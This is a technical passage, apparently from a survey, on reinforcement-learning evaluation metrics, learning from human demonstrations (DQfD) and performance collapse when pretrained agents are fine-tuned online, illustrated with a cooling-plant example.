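With high probability, an algorithm that meets this condition approaches the best policy instead of getting stuck as A does. Dann and colleagues built one, UBEV, whose cap grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the shortfall ε allows about four times as many episodes that miss by at least that much. Of the three guarantees, this is the most informative about early training because it allows fewer large shortfalls than small ones. It doesn't limit how bad a single episode can be, though, and the cap for any sizeable problem may be far more than a million episodes.

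Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always guarantee both low expected regret and a PAC cap on mistakes, even for a gambler with two slot machines. To keep expected losses low in every case, the gambler has to keep trying both machines forever, because the one that looks worse may be better. If it really is worse, each try is another mistake, so no finite cap on mistakes can hold. Uniform-PAC avoids this conflict because its regret limit holds only with high probability, so the gambler can accept a small chance of settling on the wrong machine.

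### Performance while learning and performance of a frozen copy

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes online returns, the reward an agent collects while it is learning, from offline returns, the score of a fixed copy of its policy in separate tests. A learning curve can show either, and the plots look much the same. "Frozen" is a clearer term than "offline", which here has nothing to do with training on logged data. A frozen copy usually takes no exploratory actions, and its test does not count the reward lost in gathering the training data.

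The difference matters to the plant's owner. If the curves of A and B come from frozen copies, and exploration lowers each agent's score on the live system by 5 points a step, A settles at 75 instead of 80. It then needs two million steps to make up its early losses against the existing controller, rather than the one million estimated from the frozen curve.

Atari researchers have long tested agents with learning switched off. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the games as a benchmark, gave each agent 5,000 training episodes and then 500 such test episodes. In 2017, Machado and colleagues proposed dropping the test phase and averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes before each reporting point, so that an agent has to play well while it learns. An agent whose performance has just collapsed then scores badly, however well it played before.

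Atari 100k went back to testing agents after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) follows the benchmark's usual form, in which a run's score is the average of 100 games played after training ends. The best-known benchmark for fast learning therefore measures how good a policy is after 100,000 steps, which is close to the reverse of J_eff, and leaves out how the agent played during its two hours of practice. Two agents with the same score could have lost very different amounts of reward during training.

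If an agent keeps learning on a real system, its online score is the relevant one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore score the same policy that is doing the learning, exploration included. If the owner plans to train the agent in a simulator and then freeze it, the frozen policy's score is the right measure.

### Averaging over games

Researchers usually want one overall figure for a method's performance across a benchmark's many tasks. For Atari, they first convert each game's score to the human-normalised scale, where random play is 0 and the reference human is 1. Other benchmarks use different end points. In the DeepMind Control Suite, for example, researchers divide each score by the maximum possible score of 1,000.

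Suppose that an agent trains twice on each of four games and gets these normalised scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 9.00 | 4.90 |

Only one of the eight runs beat the human, but that run accounts for three quarters of the total score and raises the mean to 1.50, well above human level.

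The usual median is the middle value of the game averages. With four games, it is halfway between the middle two, 0.20 and 0.70, which is 0.45. The 9.00 does not distort it, but the median would also still be 0.45 if the agent had scored 0 in both runs of game 1. Agarwal and colleagues observe that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores that remain after ranking all runs from all games together and discarding the lowest and highest quarters. Here the ranked scores are 0.00, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 9.00. Dropping two from each end leaves 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, which average 0.50. If both runs of game 1 scored zero, the interquartile mean would fall to 0.43, so it reflects the failure that the median misses. It also varies less than the median from one set of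 runs to another, though it can still mislead when there are only a few runs.

Discarding the lowest quarter of runs is better suited to comparing algorithms than to deciding whether to deploy one, because the discarded runs may be the ones that would have wrecked the plant. Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, which includes those runs and measures the average amount by which runs fall short of a score of 1. Runs that score above 1 count as zero shortfall, so the lucky run that scored 9.00 cannot offset the others' shortfalls. For the eight runs here, the gap is 0.50.

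## How did human demonstrations put an agent ahead in the first million steps?

In the cooling-plant example, agent A led at first because it had already trained on the old controller's logs. The best-known test of this approach used Atari games. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations for Real World Reinforcement Learning*, introduced deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), a DeepMind agent that trains on recordings of a person playing before it starts playing. They designed it for systems that have records of an earlier controller but no accurate simulator.

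The revised version of *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* reports that DQfD scored higher than a strong agent without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games over the first million steps. This is a real lead, although the comparison was easy for DQfD to win.

### Pre-training on recorded games

A person played each game between three and twelve times while software logged every state, action and reward. DQfD then updates its network 750,000 times on those recordings before it starts to play. Each update reduces a sum of four losses, which are measures of error:

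J = J_DQ + λ₁·J_n + λ₂·J_E + λ₃·J_L2

J_DQ is the squared difference between the network's Q-value for the recorded action and a one-step Q-learning target. DQfD uses double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next action and the frozen target network supplies that action's value. Separating selection from evaluation reduces the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of estimated values.

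J_n is the same kind of error measured against a ten-step target:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ · max Q(s₁₀, a)

Here s₁₀ is the state ten decisions later, so a single update can carry the value of a reward back ten decisions instead of one.

J_E is the large-margin loss, which trains the network to rate the human's action above the others. J_L2 penalises large weights to make the network less likely to memorise a small set of recordings. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, and λ₃ is 0.00001.

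### Why Q-learning alone fails on recordings

An Atari agent can choose among 18 actions, but the human took only one at each moment, so the recordings hardly ever show what the others would have led to. The network's Q-values for those other actions come from its random starting weights and from the side effects of updates to other states.

An agent that is playing can correct such errors by trying the overrated action, getting less than it expected, and lowering its estimate. During pre-training it can't try anything, and the Q-learning target spreads the errors because it uses the maximum value over all actions. Suppose the network values three actions in some state at 1.0, 1.5 and 0.7, and the human took the one worth 1.0. If the previous move earned no reward, its target should be about 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.99. Because the untried action has the highest value, the target is instead 0.99 ×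 1.5, or about 1.49. Each further round of updates carries the inflated value back one more state in the recording.

The margin loss stops this by making the human's action the highest-valued one:

J_E = max [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

In this formula, a_E is the human's action, and the maximum is over all actions a. The margin l(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action. In the example, the three sums are 1.0 + 0 = 1.0, 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The largest is 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3.

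If the other two values don't change, the loss reaches 0 once the value of the human's action rises to 2.3. In practice, an update raises that value and also lowers the value of the highest-valued alternative, so the two might end up at 1.65 and 0.85. Either way, the untried action no longer has the highest value, and the maximum in the Q-learning target is now the value of the human's action.

The margin loss would not be enough by itself either. It ranks the actions within one state but doesn't connect the values of successive states, so the network would imitate the human without learning values that Q-learning could build on once the agent began to play. DQfD needs the margin loss to behave sensibly at first and the Q-learning losses to improve later.

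The margin loss has a drawback for a plant's owner because it pushes the values of untried settings below those of the logged ones, whether or not the untried settings are better. The agent therefore starts as roughly a copy of the old controller and has to find any improvement on the live system.

### Keeping the demonstrations

Once DQfD starts playing, it adds its own transitions (each an action and its result) to the replay buffer that already holds the human's transitions. When the buffer fills, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the human's. The margin loss applies only to the human's transitions, so the agent does not learn to copy its own early mistakes.

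In the first version of DQfD, the human's play made up a fixed tenth of every training batch. The revised version lets prioritised replay set the mix. Prioritised replay draws a transition more often when the network's last prediction for it was poor, in proportion to

(|δ| + ε)^0.4

where δ is the gap between the Q-value and its target. The constant ε is 0.001 for the agent's own transitions and 1 for the human's. If the gap is 0.5 for both, the network sees the human's transition about one and a half times as often. If the gap is only 0.01, it sees the human's about six times as often. The bonus therefore matters most for moves the network already predicts well, which prioritised replay would otherwise neglect.

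Hester and colleagues tracked how often the agent sampled demonstrations relative to uniform sampling. In most games the ratio leveled off. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are hardest to find, it kept growing, probably because the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

### The experiment

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD, PDD DQN and an imitation learner on 42 Atari games, with four runs of each. PDD DQN, short for prioritised duelling double DQN, combines prioritised replay and double Q-learning with a network that estimates the worth of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The team gave PDD DQN ten-step targets too, so the ten-step loss cannot explain DQfD's lead. Unlike DQfD, PDD DQN had no recorded play, pre-training, margin loss or weight penalty. The imitation learner trained only to predict the human's actions and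 never learned from playing.

The recordings contain between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game, about 21,700 on average. At fifteen decisions a second, that is 6 to 84 minutes of play, or 24 on average. The human played some games poorly. They never did better than a draw in Pong, and they lost every recorded game of Double Dunk by at least 14 points.

All three learners received the same rescaled rewards. Earlier Atari agents clipped every reward to at most 1, so 25,000 points in Private Eye counted the same as 10. Hester and colleagues instead used the natural logarithm of one plus the reward, which turns those two rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4. They still reported results as unscaled game scores.

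### What happened

DQfD outscored PDD DQN in the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and PDD DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The learning curves show each agent's game scores during training, with exploration included.

The first version of the paper compared DQfD with a weaker baseline, double DQN without prioritised replay, the duelling network or ten-step targets. DQfD started ahead of it in 40 games. Its early lead therefore persisted against the considerably stronger baseline in the later version.

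The final scores are much closer. Hester and colleagues report each learner's score over its best three million steps, with DQfD ahead in 20 games and PDD DQN in 22.

| Game | Human's best game | DQfD | PDD DQN | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Breakout | 79 | 308 | 275 | 3.5 |
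| Pong | 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | −20.4 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

Demonstrations made the largest lasting difference in games where an agent without them hardly ever finds a reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Video Pinball, PDD DQN ended up with five times DQfD's score. Road Runner falls between these cases. Learning agents usually find a way to exploit its scoring that people don't use, and the human demonstrations covered only six minutes of play, with a top score of 20,200. DQfD still led for 36 million steps before PDD DQN caught up at around 50,000 points.

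DQfD beat the human's best recorded score in 14 of the 42 games and the human's worst in 29. The imitating network scored below the human's best in every game. In most games it could not predict all of the human's recorded moves, and Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information missing from the agent's four stacked images.

Imitation is also more fragile than DQfD. In Catch, a toy game in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling ball, the first version of DQfD learned from 1,000 transitions of perfect play. When the team replaced a tenth of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, the imitator's performance dropped a good deal, but DQfD started about as well as before.

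### Which parts mattered

Hester and colleagues removed the losses one at a time in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert to see what each contributed. Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about untried actions. Removing the ten-step loss lowered its starting performance nearly as much. In a draft of the revised paper, removing the weight penalty made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge but little in Q\*bert and most other games.

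They also ran three other ways of using the same recordings, and DQfD beat all of them in both games:

- Replay buffer spiking puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer at the start and then lets new play overwrite them.
- Human experience replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch, but has no pre-training and no loss that favours the human's actions.
- Accelerated DQN with expert trajectories (ADET) resembles DQfD but replaces the margin loss with a standard classification loss.

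ADET did much better than the other two, so having some loss that favours the human's actions seems to matter more than the exact form of that loss. The evidence is thin, because DQfD had set a record in both games. The paper doesn't show whether the margin loss is as important in Pong.

### How much the 41 games prove

PDD DQN had no demonstrations, so comparing it with DQfD can't separate the value of the recordings from the value of the algorithm. Almost any use of decent recordings should beat an agent that starts from random weights, at least at first. The imitator is a harder baseline to beat because it had the same recordings. DQfD started ahead of it in 31 games, so in the other 11, simply copying the human was at least as good at the start. Over the whole of training, imitation stayed ahead only in Pitfall, Private Eye and Solaris.

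The replay-buffer-spiking test comes closest to isolating the effect of the algorithm, because replay buffer spiking is just PDD DQN with the recordings added. But the test covers only two games, while the comparison over the first million steps covers 42.

The horizontal axis of the learning curves leaves out the recorded play and the pre-training. Counting the recorded play would shift DQfD's curve to the right by only 24 minutes of play on average, which is negligible compared with its lead of 83 million steps. The pre-training matters more. The paper's pseudo-code makes one update per action, so if a step is a frame, PDD DQN makes about 250,000 updates during its first million steps. DQfD makes three times as many before its first step. Leaving these updates out is reasonable for a plant's owner, because they take only computing time, but a researcher who wants to know which algorithm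 learns better needs them to explain part of DQfD's lead.

The exploration settings may also have favoured DQfD. The paper lists a rate of 1% random actions for both agents. That suits an agent that can already play, but if the same rate applied from the first step, an untrained agent would repeat much the same actions for a long time.

A count of wins also doesn't show how well the winner played. DQfD could lead in the first million steps while playing far worse than the person whose recordings it used. In 13 games, its average score over any three million steps never exceeded the human's worst recorded score. If the human is the policy already in use, as a plant's operator would be, those 13 games are failures no matter how quickly DQfD overtook PDD DQN. The paper concludes that DQfD is the better choice for "any real-world application" with this type of data. That is probably right when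 the alternative is an agent that starts from nothing, but the Atari results mostly leave open whether DQfD would satisfy an owner who already has a working controller.

The text also gives conflicting figures for some results. The abstract and results give 83 million steps for PDD DQN to catch up, while the discussion gives 82 million. The draft gives 82 million in both its results and its discussion, so 83 million is almost certainly the updated figure. For Pitfall, the text reports a best average score of 394, as the draft did, but the published table gives 50.8. The difference in step counts doesn't affect the argument, but the Pitfall discrepancy matters because the paper calls Pitfall perhaps the hardest Atari game.

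### Are the steps frames or decisions?

Hester and colleagues never define a step. In their pseudo-code, the agent takes one action per step, which would make a step a decision, but the rest of the evidence points to frames. The full run matches the usual budget of 200 million frames, and the paper says the agent's own experience exceeds the demonstrations by "three orders of magnitude". The demonstrations are clearly counted in decisions, because a game of Freeway always lasts about two and a quarter minutes and the recordings hold 2,048 transitions per game, which fits only if each transition covers four frames. If the run was 200 million frames, the agent made about 2,300 decisions for each one in the recordings. If it was 200 million decisions, the agent made about 9,200 for each one, which is closer to four orders of magnitude.

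Frames are therefore the likelier reading, but the paper does not settle it.

| Reported steps | If steps are frames | If steps are decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million | 21 million decisions, 16 days of play | 83 million decisions, 64 days |
| 200 million | 50 million decisions, 39 days | 200 million decisions, 154 days |

On either reading, an agent like PDD DQN would never catch up within the life of a slow system such as a cooling plant. At one decision every five minutes, even 21 million decisions take almost 200 years.

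### Demonstrations since DQfD

Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines the main improvements to DQN and uses no demonstrations, soon overtook DQfD's final scores. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on DQfD, reported in *Observe and Look Further* that the median human-normalised score on the 42 games was 231 percent for Rainbow and 113 percent for DQfD. Rainbow did at least as well as DQfD in 31 games. These scores were measured after long training, so they don't affect DQfD's early lead.

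Pohlen and colleagues then built a larger successor, Ape-X DQfD, which runs 128 copies of the agent at once and has no pre-training phase. Throughout training, a quarter of every batch comes from the human's recorded games, and the margin loss applies only to the single best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ape-X DQfD scored 29,384, against 4,638 for DQfD. In tests on six games, removing the recordings badly hurt performance where rewards were rare. In Seaquest, where random exploration works, the agent did as well or better without them. Removing only the margin loss made little difference, unlike in DQfD. Pohlen and colleagues think this is because the loss covered so little of the data. Another possible reason is that the margin loss matters mainly for pre-training, which Ape-X DQfD skips.

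More recent work tries to learn from fewer recordings. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) addresses the problem of ungrounded values by estimating the values of the states in a handful of demonstrations and using them as targets for Q-learning, rather than pushing down the values of untried actions. Its tests so far cover only fairly simple environments.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, need only one recorded success and no separate pre-training phase. A penalty pulls the agent's actions back towards the demonstrator's only when they differ by more than a set threshold, so the agent can still find better actions. On simulated tasks with a robot hand and in a kitchen, it reached 100 percent success within a million steps, while the rival methods either lost performance after peaking or failed to learn. The agent also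 learned four tasks on physical robots and, on average, finished them in 41 percent fewer steps than the demonstration.

Other methods get more out of one demonstration by changing what the agent has to learn. In *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns to edit a recorded movement. It decides when each stage of the movement should end and how far to shift or turn it to match where the objects are now, so it makes a few decisions per attempt instead of hundreds. Across 15 simulated robot-arm tasks, its best version succeeded 92.7 percent of the time and appeared after 53,700 interactions on average. Before any training, the recorded movement already worked 67.3 percent of the time with random stage lengths and a simple shift to each object's new position. A language model had also divided the task into stages beforehand, so the agent had more help than a single recording.

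*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) uses the demonstration as a set of starting points. The agent first practises from states near the end of the recording, a move or two from success, and works backwards to the beginning. It then practises from starting positions that are not in the recording. With one demonstration per task, it came close to a 100 percent success rate on 14 simulated robot tasks within an hour. It did almost as well when it used only the recorded states and not the actions. But the hour is computing time across many parallel simulations, so it can include a very large number of steps. The method also requires setting the environment to any chosen state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a working cooling plant.

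## Does a pretrained agent stay competent once it starts learning online?

Pretrained agents often get worse soon after they start learning online, sometimes until they do little better than random control, and then need thousands of steps to recover. The cooling-plant example left out this drop. Agent A began at the score it had reached by training on the old controller's logs and improved steadily.

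In offline-to-online learning, an agent trains on recorded data, then keeps learning by acting in the environment. DQfD is an early example. Researchers test most newer methods on D4RL, a public set of recordings from simulated bodies that run and hop, a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand.

Most of these methods train two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor is the policy, trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic overrates a poor action, the actor soon starts taking it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for the online phase, also rewards the actor for varying its actions.

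Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the fall as

(worst online return − starting return) / starting return

so an agent that drops from 60 to 15 gets −0.75. They pretrained policies for three simulated bodies on data of varying quality and then switched to SAC. With two of the bodies, every agent dropped to a near-random level before it recovered. With the third, the better policies suffered large falls. The pretrained agents did all eventually beat SAC trained from scratch, so the pretraining still had some value.

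### How a worse action comes to look better

Part of the cause is a precaution during pretraining against overrating actions that the logs lack, the problem that DQfD's margin loss addresses. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning from logs, adds a penalty to the usual error:

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing the penalty lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of logged actions. As a side effect, Q-values can end up far below the true returns, even for good actions.

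In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) attribute the fall to these low values. Suppose that in some state the pretrained policy takes a familiar action worth 10, and a new action is worth only 6.

| Stage | Familiar action | New action | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 6 | |
| Estimate after pessimistic pretraining | 4 | 2 | Familiar |
| Estimate after trying the new action online | 4 | 6 | New |
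| Estimate after more play | 10 | 6 | Familiar |

Suppose pretraining correctly ranks a familiar action above a new one but underestimates both, valuing the familiar action at 4. When the agent tries the new action, real rewards raise its estimate to 6, so the actor shifts towards the worse action. The agent then loses reward until further play corrects the familiar action's value, which takes longer because it now chooses that action less often. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's performance recovered as its Q-values rose to their true scale.

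Estimates that are too high do similar damage. Wang and colleagues consider a new action that leads to a state missing from the logs. Pretraining never updated that state's value estimate, so it might be 15 by chance. If the action earns no immediate reward, its target is then about 14.9, which ranks it above a familiar action correctly valued at 10. To see whether this happens in practice, they examined SAC after 10,000 updates. Its policy had shifted towards actions that the pretrained critic rated highly but the pretrained policy avoided. InAC, a more cautious method, mostly did not shift this way.

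The updates also overwrite what the networks learned from the logs. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, trained agents online with less and less of the logged data. The critic's error stayed small on new data but grew on the old data. Its targets relied on the low values that pretraining had given to unfamiliar actions, so those low values spread to the states the agent was visiting, which the paper calls a "downward spiral". By the time the values recovered, the policy had often lost its skill.

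Unlearning is a drop in performance that the agent may recover from, while forgetting destroys the pretrained skill so thoroughly that recovery is nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task without the logged pretraining data, CQL and IQL fell to almost no successes and stayed there.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, offer a geometric explanation. They blended the weights of a pretrained network with those of the same network after fine-tuning, in different proportions, and tested each blend. In tasks where fine-tuning caused a fall, the blends in between performed worse than either end, as if a valley separated two hills. Training need not follow the straight line between the two networks, so this is evidence of an association and not proof of a cause. But enlarging the logged dataset did not remove the fall, even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy, which counts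 against the idea that thin data is the whole problem.

### Calibrated pretraining and later remedies

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), keeps CQL's caution but stops it from going too far. They call a critic calibrated if, in every logged state, its value for the learned policy is at least the true value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the logs:

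average Q(s, a) over the policy's actions ≥ V(s)

V(s) is the reference policy's expected return from state s, estimated from the rewards that followed s in the logs. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with max(Q(s, a), V(s)) in the first half of CQL's penalty, so the penalty stops pushing a Q-value down once it falls below V(s).

In the two-action example, suppose the old controller earned 7 from this state. Calibration keeps the familiar action's estimate at about 7, so a new action whose estimate rises to 6 cannot overtake it, though one worth 8 still could. Calibration therefore keeps the agent from falling below the old controller's level, but it does not prevent every drop in performance or correct values that are too high.

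Across 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 out of 100 during fine-tuning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Cal-QL's regret, on a scale where 1 is worst, was 0.22, against 0.38 for the next best method. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL helped most when the logs covered a narrow range of behaviour. With varied logs, the two methods performed alike because CQL's value estimates were already about the right size.

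Those experiments mixed the logs into training throughout. Zhou and colleagues found that without the logs, Cal-QL also dropped at first and then struggled to improve on its pretrained level. But keeping the logs slows training and lowers the final score. Their alternative, Warm-start RL, runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps to collect fresh data, then discards the logs and trains with SAC, without pessimism. They tested it on a real robot arm fitting a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of collecting data and 7 minutes of learning, the arm succeeded in all 20. A competing method that started from scratch with the same logs had no successes after 50 minutes. In simulation, Warm-start RL's performance still fell at first but recovered quickly.

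Warm-up has done less well in newer tests. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the warm-up, the number of updates per step and the strength of Cal-QL's penalty, but none of these changes reliably prevented an early collapse when the logs were unavailable. Tuning Cal-QL helped in two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. Penalising the critic for moving away from its pretrained values made it change more slowly, but performance still collapsed.

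They therefore hold back the actor instead. At each update it maximises

average Q − β · KL(new policy, pretrained policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight β starts high and shrinks steadily to zero. Over six tasks, this method had the best average final success rate and much smaller early falls. With β fixed, the agent was stable but improved less. With no hold on the policy at all, it collapsed.

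How long an agent should stay close to its pretrained policy depends on how good that policy is. If the best possible score is 100 and the policy scores 60, each step spent close to it adds about 40 points of regret. If it scores 95, each step adds only 5, so the agent can stay close for longer. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, staying close clearly reduced the drop in performance when the pretrained policy was strong and made less difference when it was weak. On two harder tasks, the agent did not improve at all.

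How an agent stays close to its pretrained behaviour also matters. Some methods imitate the actions in their training data. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that once the pretraining data is no longer available, the agent imitates its own recent, narrow experience, which quickly erases the pretrained behaviour. Freezing the imitation model instead gave substantially better results across seven groups of tasks.

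de Lara and Shkurti change the pretraining. Their method, SMAC, shapes the critic so that its values rise towards actions that are common in the better recordings. In all six of their tasks, SMAC moved to SAC without a fall, and in four its regret was 34 to 58 percent lower than the best rival's. Cal-QL fell in three of four tasks in the same comparison, even though every agent had a 5,000-step warm-up and drew half of each batch from the logs.

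### Methods that fall and methods that barely improve

Wang and colleagues argue that much of this work replaces one problem with another. They started three protective methods from near-optimal policies: one keeps a frozen copy of the old policy to choose from, one penalises change, and one uses ten critics to produce cautious estimates. Each method's performance dropped sharply in at least one of two environments. Three more cautious methods, including InAC, mostly avoided the drop but learned slowly, and in a couple of environments SAC finished well ahead of all of them.

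Their remedy builds on Jump Start, an earlier method in which a frozen pretrained policy takes most of the steps in each attempt and a learning policy takes over near the end, where a mistake has little time to cause harm. As results hold up, the learning policy takes over earlier. A tolerance setting determines how readily this happens, and Wang and colleagues found that the right tolerance was smaller for strong starting policies than for weak ones. An owner can't find it by trial and error without running bad settings on the real system.

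Automatic Jump Start doesn't need the tolerance. It combines a guiding policy, which InAC keeps improving, with an exploring policy trained by SAC. It estimates how well the combination would perform, using a value network trained first on the logs and then on new data, and lets the exploring policy control more steps only when the estimate supports it. Wang and colleagues ran it 15 times in each of nine settings, with default parameters. Its performance dropped only slightly more than InAC's, and it finished about as well as SAC. When the guiding policy started out near-optimal on HalfCheetah, the exploring policy controlled fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in an attempt.

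This is close to what a plant owner would want, but the tests cover only three simulated bodies, and the safeguard depends on how accurate the performance estimate is.

### Whether to protect the policy or the logs

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that methods that work in some tasks fail in others because they protect the wrong thing. They compare the pretrained policy's average return with the average return in its training data, on a scale where random control scores about 0 and an expert about 1.

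- In the Superior regime, the policy is better than its data. One set of hopping recordings averages 0.15, and Cal-QL learned a policy from it that scores 1.00.
- In the Inferior regime, the policy is worse. One kitchen dataset has 19 perfect recordings, but Cal-QL's policy scores only 0.04.
- In the Comparable regime, the gap is smaller than 0.05.

Li and colleagues predict that fine-tuning should protect whichever is better, the pretrained policy or the logged data. Warm-up and continued pessimism protect the policy. Drawing half of each training batch from the logs protects the data, and if the policy is poor, the agent can then also reset its networks to random weights.

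They tested this prediction on 21 datasets with three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 settings with ten runs each. It was right in 45 settings, and the opposite happened in 3. It held in 24 of 32 Superior settings, 19 of 23 Inferior ones and only 2 of 8 Comparable ones. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.05, it would have been right in 37 of the 63, so the count depends somewhat on the choice of margin.

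These counts mostly compare scores from the last 50,000 of 500,000 online steps, so they are evidence about later performance. The paper's appendix gives figures for the early fall. These are the averages for the Superior regime:

| Added to plain online learning | Largest fall, first 50,000 steps | Best gain, first 50,000 steps | Best gain, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
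| 5,000-step warm-up | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Continued pessimism | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Logs in each batch | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Logs and a reset | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Logs and continued pessimism | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Warm-up produced the largest long-run gain but hardly reduced the drop in performance. Combining the logs with continued pessimism nearly eliminated the drop but produced the smallest gain by 500,000 steps. Results varied widely between settings, so the small differences mean little.

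An owner who can run only 50,000 steps has an easier choice than the long-run column suggests, because keeping the logs and the pessimism gives up 0.04 of the gain and avoids 0.28 of the fall. The owner still has to know which regime applies, which is difficult. The logs show their own average return, but to find the policy's return the owner must either run the policy or rely on an estimate from the same logs.

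### How long recovery takes

The most direct figures come from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its method, HiP3, pretrains a pool of policies, some bolder than others, and picks one for each state as it learns online. An appendix reports when performance first returned to its starting level in 24 fine-tuning runs, three on each of eight tasks. The median was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 did within 38,000.

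The median recovery time was 7,000 to 11,000 steps on the running tasks and 17,000 to 26,000 on the hopping tasks. In half of the tasks, the simulator's gravity, friction and rewards differed from those in the recordings, but recovery took about as long as in the unchanged tasks.

These figures may be optimistic for a system that already works well, because the 24 runs began from policies trained on random or mixed-quality data, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger starting policies tend to fall further. The figures also describe a single method, and on the unchanged tasks Cal-QL's average fall was less than half as large as HiP3's. When an agent first returns to its starting level, it has not yet made up the reward it lost during the drop.

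### What the fall costs a real system

For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 12,000 steps take 20 minutes and 38,000 take about an hour. At one decision every five minutes, 12,000 steps take about six weeks and 38,000 take more than four months.

Suppose a pretrained agent starts level with the cooling plant's existing controller, at 70. Its score falls steadily to 40 and then climbs back to 70, taking 12,000 steps in all, so it loses an average of 15 points a step, or 180,000 in total. If it then settles at 80, it needs another 18,000 steps, about two months, to make up the loss. An owner might accept that, or might end the trial in its third week, when the score is lowest. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling, where the existing controller may waste energy but keeps patients comfortable. A learning agent has to keep them just as comfortable while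 it looks for savings. Cho and colleagues add that in healthcare and robotics, a collapse in performance can lead to harmful decisions.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that once a policy starts collecting new data, it must meet the same safety requirements as any live controller, however carefully it was pretrained. It recommends strict monitoring during fine-tuning.

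The paper on HiP3 proposes two safeguards: keeping the offline policy as a fallback, and delaying aggressive updates. A fallback can take over one action at a time. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which fine-tunes robots on physical handling tasks, estimates the safety risk of each action the learning policy proposes and uses a separate recovery policy when the estimate is above a threshold. A fallback that waits for the average score to drop is slower. On a plant with five-minute decisions, an average over 100 steps covers more than eight hours of poor control. Neither kind of fallback guarantees that the agent will do at least as well as the existing policy.

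Delaying updates does little harm, because the pretrained policy keeps running the system in the meantime. A 5,000-step warm-up would take about 17 days on the plant. But experiments by Li and Cho and their colleagues suggest that a delay may only postpone the fall in performance. Wang and colleagues similarly find that updating the policy in batches, with a stable policy in control between updates, helps but does not fully prevent the fall. There is better evidence for limiting how far each update can move the policy, though this slows improvement if the limit stays in place too long. If the pretrained policy already beats the old controller, the owner can also avoid the fall by keeping the policy frozen, as long as the plant does not change.

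## How can an agent that starts from nothing learn in fewer steps?

Pretraining needs either a good simulator or records from an earlier controller, and some systems have neither. An agent on such a system starts from random weights and can shorten its bad early period only by learning more from each step. Newer agents do this much better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, list interquartile mean scores on Atari 100k, where agents get two hours of play and a score of 1 matches the human reference player. A 2019 retuning of the Rainbow agent scores 0.18, and BBF, from 2023, scores 1.05.

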